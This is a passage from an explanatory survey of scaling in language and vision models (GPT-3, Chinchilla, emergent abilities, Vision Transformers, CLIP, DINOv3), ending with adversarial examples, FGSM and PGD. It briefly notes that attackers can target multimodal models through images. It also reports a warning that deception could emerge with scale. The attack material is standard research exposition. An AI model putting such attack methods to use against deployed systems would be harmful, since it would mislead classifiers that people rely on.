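Arithmetic improved much more suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and everything harder less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit problems. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorised answers explain little of this accuracy.

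OpenAI also showed people in the United States short news articles and asked which were machine-written. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, though the 760-million-parameter model was easier to spot than the one half its size.

GPT-3 failed at several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using questions chosen to be difficult for language models. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 175 billion parameters did no better than chance on it. No version could reverse the letters of a word, a task made harder because the models receive tokens that cover much of a word instead of individual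 letters. In longer texts GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

Some of the good scores may also be inflated, because a bug left parts of the test sets in the training data. Retraining was too expensive, so the team compared scores on clean and possibly contaminated questions. It found little difference for most tests but marked a few results as doubtful.

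### The Chinchilla correction

For two years most developers copied GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and made the model bigger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for their budgets. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between size and text in three ways. One was to fit the formula

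$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. When $6ND$ is fixed, a larger model reduces the parameter term but increases the text term, and the best size minimizes their sum.

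All three methods gave about the same answer: parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of the computation. The ratio came out near 20 tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into $C \approx 6ND$ gives

$$C \approx 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{C/120}$$

For GPT-3's budget, this means a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

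Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues. First, Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen as it normally does by the end of training. This made short runs on little text look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Second, many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the curve bends slightly at larger sizes.

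To test this, Google's DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects. This was the only comparison at that scale, and the two models also differed slightly in tokeniser and optimiser, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap.

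The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. For a model of 175 billion parameters, the paper gives 3.7 trillion tokens in a table and 4.2 trillion in the text. The parametric formula favoured smaller models than the other two methods did, and the range given for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate that fit from a partial reconstruction of the data, disputed the confidence intervals.

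| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

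(The last column uses $6ND$, except for PaLM, where the computation is the published figure and the token count follows from it.)

PaLM, a next-token predictor that Google introduced in April 2022, still followed the older pattern of training large models on relatively little data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, a model of its size should have been trained on about 11 trillion tokens. PaLM nevertheless set records on three sets of arithmetic word problems using few-shot prompts alone, beating the fine-tuned models that had held the earlier records.

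Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but this calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Running a model takes $2N$ operations per token, a third as many as training, so running it will have used more compute than training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that threshold would be 4.2 trillion tokens. Developers who expect heavy use therefore often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

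### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its users and regulators care about what it can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On MMLU, for example, models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

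Prompting methods showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, helped with maths problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

The Word in Context benchmark is perhaps the most instructive case. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that a decoder trained on next-token prediction was the wrong kind of model for the task. They suggested using a model that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed, but PaLM, another decoder, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the decoder design was not the obstacle.

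In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $p^5$:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole answer | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

Steady progress on digits looks like a long period of no improvement followed by a sudden jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but accepted that some jumps could be real. The 2025 paper also reports abrupt changes in small models, using continuous internal measures instead of test scores to detect them.

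Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even at sizes where the score stayed flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. But multiple-choice scores also have a threshold, which weakens this objection. The model gets no credit until it gives the right option a higher probability than every other option. The gaps between model sizes also add to the impression of a jump. OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so GPT-3's leap in arithmetic could have been gradual.

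Schaeffer and colleagues therefore have the better explanation for many of the published curves, but their explanation doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. A sum with four of its five digits right is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, as is a program that almost runs. To predict when a model will become useful at a task, researchers need to know both the underlying smooth measure and how it translates into success. Wei and colleagues couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

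Developers have to decide which dangers to test for, and which safeguards to prepare, before they know what a larger model can do. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as skills, including inadvertent deception and harmful content. Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat falsehoods, but the largest Gopher model later scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version. Part of the difference may be due to the test's makers having picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Still, a forecast based only on the GPT-3 models would have wrongly predicted worse scores for larger models.

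Factors other than size also affect what a model can do. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A parameter count below some threshold is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

### A trillion parameters, most of them idle

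In GPT-3 every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by replacing the feed-forward network in a layer with many alternative ones, called experts. A small router, trained along with the rest, scores the experts for each token and uses only the top few:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,\text{FFN}_i(x)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $i$ for the token $x$. Adding experts adds parameters but hardly any computation per token. Google used this method to pass a trillion parameters in 2021 with Switch Transformer and GLaM. Hoffmann and colleagues noted, however, that the computational benefit seemed to diminish for very large models.

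By late 2026, developers were offering such models for general use. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. It has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, by the $2N$ rule, needs less than a third of the computation per token. It must still hold all its parameters in memory, which takes about 2 terabytes at the common 16 bits each. Mistral trained it in roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs and published the weights in late October. DeepSeek-V4 is larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

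OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the largest known model isn't necessarily the largest one. A published parameter count is also less informative than it was in 2020, because some models now use as little as 5% of their parameters on each token. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter came from models that use all their parameters on every token, so it isn't obvious whether to apply it to the total count or the active count.

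Developers have also moved computation away from pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programs, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This can improve a model without adding parameters. Further training after a model's first release can do the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence.

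The rest of the shift is towards computation during inference, when the model is used. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, a trained version of chain-of-thought prompting. Mistral offers Large 4 with three reasoning modes that trade cost against performance. With 49 billion active parameters, the model needs about 10¹³ operations for a direct answer of 100 tokens, and about 10¹⁵ if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann don't cover this computation, because they predict only the loss from pre-training.

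## Vision Transformers from image patches to 22 billion parameters

Image models adopted the Transformer about three years after translation systems did, and they have stayed much smaller than language models. ViT-22B, which Google presented in 2023 as the largest Vision Transformer to date, has about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-3.

The amount of computation attention requires held image models back at first. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so if each pixel were a token, every attention head would have to compute about 2.5 billion scores. Some researchers limited attention to neighbouring pixels or to single rows and columns, but these patterns were hard to run efficiently on existing chips. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) kept ordinary attention and used larger tokens.

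### An image as 196 tokens

Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. A head then needs only about 38,000 scores. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a single table of weights, $E$, turns them into a vector of the model's width. This replaces the embedding lookup for words. The model puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position vector to every token:

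$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

From there on, the model is a standard Transformer encoder. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, and after the last layer a classifier uses the token's vector to score each label.

The position vectors only number the patches in reading order, so the model starts training with no information about which patches lie above one another. It learned this from the images, and patches in the same row or column ended up with similar position vectors. Supplying two-dimensional coordinates did not improve performance. In a test with five labelled examples per class, a model without position vectors scored 61.4%, against 64.2% with them, so classification depends much more on what the patches contain than on where they are.

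The team built ViT in three sizes, Base (86 million parameters), Large (307 million) and Huge (632 million). In a name such as ViT-L/16, the letter is the model size and the number is the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation but hardly any more parameters, so the parameter count is a rather poor guide to computation for image models. ViT-B/16 scored 84.2% on ImageNet, compared with 80.7% for ViT-B/32, but took four times as much computation to train.

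### Data in place of convolution

A ViT cuts the image into patches but otherwise has to learn from data the regularities that are built into convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much data this takes by pre-training models on three datasets and then fine-tuning each model on ImageNet. The largest dataset, JFT-300M, belongs to Google and has noisy labels. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

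| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When pre-trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base, and both trailed ResNets of comparable size. With JFT-300M, the order reversed. After some extra tuning, ViT-H/14 reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet pre-trained on the same images, and ViT-H/14 took a quarter of the chip time to pre-train.

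The team had adjusted the training settings to help the models on the smaller datasets, which could have affected the comparison, so they also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with fixed settings. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. In this pair, the Transformer overtakes the ResNet somewhere in the tens of millions of images.

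The trained models seem to have learned to do part of what convolution does. In the lowest layers, some heads attended across most of the image while others attended only to nearby patches. These local heads were less pronounced in hybrid models, which put a ResNet in front of the Transformer, so they probably serve the same function as early convolutional layers. Convolution's built-in assumptions saved computation in a small hybrid but not in the largest one. The small hybrid scored 84.9% with less than half the training computation that ViT-B/16 needed for 84.2%, while the largest hybrid and a plain ViT-L/16 both scored 87.12% with nearly the same computation.

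### Two billion parameters and a floor under the error

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, looked for a scaling law like the ones for language. They trained models from 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, and fitted the error rate $E$ of the best models to the training computation $C$:

$$E = a\,(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

Without $c$ and $d$ this is an ordinary power law. The constant $d$ is there because even a trivial classifier gets some images right, so the smallest models do better than a power law would predict. The constant $c$ is an error rate that no amount of computation removes.

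Their largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. They also froze its weights and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. This scored 84.86% with ten labelled photographs per class, less than 1% of ImageNet, and 69.52% with one per class. The 34-layer ResNet from He and colleagues had reached 75% using the entire training set, though ViT-G/14 had already been trained on nearly 3 billion other labelled images.

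Model size and pre-training data had to grow together. On the ten-photograph test, ViT-L/16's error stayed at 27% with only 30 million pre-training images and fell to 19% with the larger collections. The smallest model gained nothing from larger collections. As in language, larger models also learned more from each image. The smallest model had to process nearly 100 times as many images to match ViT-L/16 on this test.

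Part of the error floor comes from wrong or ambiguous labels in ImageNet. On a version with cleaned-up labels, ViT-G/14 scored 90.81% and ViT-H/14, with a third of the parameters, scored 90.72%. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that the test was close to saturation.

### Why training failed at 8 billion parameters

When Google tried to train larger Vision Transformers, the training loss of models with about 8 billion parameters shot up after a few thousand steps. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) traced this to attention scores that became so large that softmax gave almost all the weight to a single token. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ didn't prevent this because it corrects for the number of entries in the query and key vectors, not for growth in their values during training.

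The cure was to apply layer normalisation to the queries and keys before multiplying them:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\text{LN}(Q)\,\text{LN}(K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Ignoring a learned scale factor, a normalised vector of $d_k$ numbers has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the dot product of two such vectors can't exceed $d_k$. Attention scores are these dot products divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so they can't exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 11.3 for the heads of ViT-22B. With normalisation, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the team went on to train one with 22 billion parameters.

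ViT-22B was trained on about 4 billion labelled images, used roughly three times each at 256 tokens per image, for a total of about 3 trillion tokens. By the $6N$ rule, this took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, somewhat more than GPT-3's training, although ViT-22B has far fewer parameters.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for a linear classifier on frozen models. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that earlier networks misclassified.

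| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.3 billion | 86.66 | 63.84 | 67.96 |
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 88.98 | 69.55 | 78.79 |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 89.26 | 71.54 | 81.56 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.51 | 74.30 | 83.80 |

Going from ViT-e's 3.9 billion parameters to ViT-22B's 21.7 billion raised ImageNet accuracy by a quarter of a point. Fine-tuning ViT-e at a higher resolution raised its accuracy far more, to 90.9%. ViT-22B still beat ViT-e by more than two points on the two harder tests, so ImageNet alone understates the benefit of size. In segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in a scene, ViT-22B scored 2.3 points above ViT-G when both were trained on 1,200 labeled images, but the two scored about the same with the full training set.

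Size also brought the model closer to human vision in its reliance on shape rather than texture. If researchers give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, most networks classify it as an elephant. They go by shape in only 20 to 30% of such cases, while people do so in 96%. A version of ViT-22B fine-tuned on ImageNet went by shape in 87%, the highest figure recorded for a model at the time. This result doesn't show how the model would respond to images altered to fool it.

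### CLIP and learning from captions

The labels in Google's collection come from a fixed list of about 30,000 classes. Captions can describe far more and are plentiful on the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), at OpenAI, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying text. Existing collections were too small for this. One collection of 100 million photographs had only 15 million left after they removed images without a usable English title or description. They therefore built their own collection by searching the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per term.

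For CLIP, OpenAI first tried to train a model to write each image's caption word for word. The model learned slowly because people may write almost anything next to a picture. A simpler model that predicted which words would occur, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Training the model to choose the right caption from a batch was another four times as efficient.

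CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. For a batch of $N$ pairs, each encoder produces $N$ vectors, all scaled to length 1. The dot product $s_{ij}$ then measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$, and the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The method is called contrastive training because each correct pair is compared with incorrect ones. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At the starting value of 0.07, a caption with a similarity of 0.3 gets about four times the probability of one with 0.2. At 0.01, the lowest value allowed, it gets about 22,000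 times the probability. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared over a billion combinations of images and captions.

To classify a photograph, a user encodes the names of the possible classes as short texts and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. This zero-shot method matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images. An earlier attempt at zero-shot classification from web text had reached 11.5%. Dehghani and colleagues report a score of 76.2% for the best CLIP model. They reached 85.9% by training a text encoder to match a frozen ViT-22B.

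### Joining an image encoder to a language model

CLIP can compare an image with a text but can't answer questions about the image. To build a model that can, developers connect an image encoder to a language model. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) describes a common way to do this. The encoder produces vectors for the image, and a small network called an adapter converts them to the width the language model uses. The language model then processes them along with the words of the question. Developers first train only the adapter, then train it together with the language model, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. Because the image enters the same sequence as the user's instructions, attackers can also target the model through the image.

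Developers mostly chose CLIP-style encoders for this. The alternative was self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions. In DINOv2, a widely used method from Meta, a "student" network receives different crops of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches that are masked in its input. Self-supervised encoders did well at classification and segmentation but worse at answering questions, especially about charts and text in images.

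Fan and colleagues suspected that the training data explained part of the gap between CLIP and self-supervised encoders. They trained both on the same 2 billion web images, at five sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and connected each encoder to the same 8-billion-parameter language model. On 16 question-answering tests, the CLIP models stopped improving after about 3 billion parameters. The self-supervised models kept improving up to 7 billion, and their average score passed CLIP's at 5 billion. When trained on ImageNet alone, larger self-supervised models did no better than smaller ones, so the variety of the data mattered as much as the size.

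The encoders were trained without captions, but language still influenced the choice of images. The images came from MetaCLIP, a collection that follows CLIP's procedure of selecting images by their captions.

### Larger encoders that lose track of detail

Training at this size eventually harmed segmentation. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised encoder of 6.7 billion parameters for a million steps. Its classification accuracy rose throughout, but its segmentation score peaked at around 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. The vectors for individual patches had grown too similar to the vector for the whole image.

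They solved this by adding a loss that ties the model to an earlier version of itself. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the current patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold those of the earlier model. Then $XX^T$ lists how similar each patch is to every other, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^T - X_G X_G^T \right\rVert^2$$

The patch vectors can still change as long as their similarities to each other stay about the same. Meta calls this Gram anchoring. It raised the score on ADE20k, a segmentation test scored from 0 to 100, from 50.3 to 55.7, and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.2 points.

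Without such care, a larger encoder can perform worse than a smaller one. The 7-billion-parameter model from Fan and colleagues scored 42.7 on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for a 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2 model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DINOv2 had some extra training at high resolution. Data selection also made a large difference. Meta selected 1.7 billion of 17 billion Instagram images to cover as many kinds of content as possible. In short trial runs, its final mix scored 87.0% on a test of plant and animal species, against 70.1% for unselected images.

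The remedy may not work the same way at every model size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a variant of Gram anchoring that takes its reference from another model. The variant made it much easier to match the same point across different views in a Base-sized ViT, but did not do so consistently in a Large one. Developers of specialised encoders have still adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), for example, applies it to microscope images of tissue.

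### The case for convolution

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. But the ResNet design dated from 2015, and Smith, Brock and colleagues argued in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that such comparisons were unfair to convolution. They pre-trained NFNet, a newer convolutional design, on 4 billion of Google's labelled images. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with their estimates of training time on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

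| Model | Design | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With a further fine-tuning technique, the NFNet reached 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any sensible design. Their estimates are rough, and they had optimised the NFNet for this chip. On the older TPU-v3 it would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, surely a misprint), slightly more than the first two Transformers in the table. They also compared accuracy only on ImageNet, where all large models score similarly.

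Other work supports convolutions, though. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found modernised convolutional networks equal to or better than Swin, a ViT variant, at similar sizes. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% accuracy. The claim that attention gives better accuracy on photographs is therefore weak. Attention's practical advantage is that a model for both images and text can use the same components to process each.

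### Why image encoders stayed smaller

The dispute over convolution also produced a good argument against very large encoders. SoViT-400m, which has about 400 million parameters and a carefully chosen shape, scored within 0.15 points of ViT-G/14, a model more than four times its size.

A large encoder also takes a lot of computation to use, because it must process every patch of every picture. At $2N$ operations per token, ViT-22B needs about 10¹³ operations for one small image, roughly what Mistral's Large 4 needs to write a 100-token answer. ViT-L/16 needs about a ninetieth of that. Developers can avoid most of this computation through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A ViT-L/16 distilled from ViT-22B scored 89.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, about a point more than the best earlier model of that size and design. Meta distilled DINOv3 into models of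 21 to 840 million parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues report that the 300-million-parameter version comes close to the original on many tasks. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound scans, uses these small versions to represent DINOv3.

The training signal may be another limit. A language model learns from a correct answer at every token, whereas ViT-22B had one set of labels for each 256-token image, and CLIP has one caption per image. Self-supervised encoders also have targets for individual patches, which might be why those of Fan and colleagues kept improving where CLIP levelled off. If the training signal is the limit, larger encoders could still be useful, at least as teachers for small ones.

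## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

ImageNet scores measure a classifier's accuracy on photographs that nobody has tampered with. In 2013, seven years before the Vision Transformer, researchers found that a network could do well on such photographs and still misclassify almost any of them after a tiny, deliberate change.

### Changes too small to notice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

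$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $n$ is the number of pixel values, and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps every pixel value in its valid range. Solving this exactly is too hard when $f$ is a neural network, so they approximated the answer with a gradient-based optimiser, which requires white-box access.

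"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for small changes to images that make a network misclassify them. The tests covered AlexNet, several small networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

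Random changes to an image reduce a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Changes designed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

An altered image that fools one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. Changes just large enough to defeat one network fooled a network trained on the other half only 5 to 8% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to between 22 and 50%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

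Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, attackers can target a system without seeing its internals. They can train their own network, craft an adversarial image against it, and send that image to the target system. They may not even need a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, barely visible patterns that cause a network to misclassify most natural images and that transfer to other networks.

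### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be rare points scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the image $x$ by $\eta$ changes the score by

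$$w^\top(x+\eta) - w^\top x = w^\top \eta$$

If an attacker can change each value by at most $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, the attacker raises the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative weight. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each moves by one step of 1/255 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the shift is

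$$\tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, this is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.015 if every weight were exactly 0.01 in size.

Neural networks aren't linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as if it were linear around the image and took one step in the harmful direction:

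$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one forward and one backward pass. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, although people could still read them easily. The network's average probability for its wrong answers was 97.6%.

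The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change aligned with one network's weights tends to align with another's. When the neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they assigned the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the strict version, which assumes that the network is linear around each image. It examines networks made up of many exactly linear pieces and finds that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. However, the attack only requires the loss to keep rising overall as the change to the image crosses from one piece to the next.

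### Patterns that people don't use

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained network has weights that respond to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the network has these weights because they help it predict the label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern, whether or not a person would notice it.

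In the two-class case, with labels $y$ of −1 and +1, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. It improves accuracy on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse it.

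To test whether such features exist, they picked a random target class for each training image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then labeled it as that class. The new labels would look like nonsense to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%.

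Some of that 63.3% may come from visible features that correlate with the new labels. To address this, a second version of the experiment gave every image in an original class the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible object would push it towards a wrong answer on the test. The network still scored 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the small changes contain information that helps classify real photographs.

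This gives another reason why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data will pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original network.

They acknowledge that the explanation doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. The patterns aren't necessarily meaningless to people, either. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed for one image on several networks can reveal recognisable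 shapes, such as a frog.

The two accounts are compatible, because a model that learns many weak patterns that predict the label would have the sort of weights that let small input changes add up. The relabelling experiment is the stronger evidence about where those weights come from. If its result holds, better accuracy on ordinary images is no reason to expect better resistance to adversarial examples.

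### Training against the worst case

FGSM uses the gradient at only one point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. Other values may turn back as the gradient changes. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer.)

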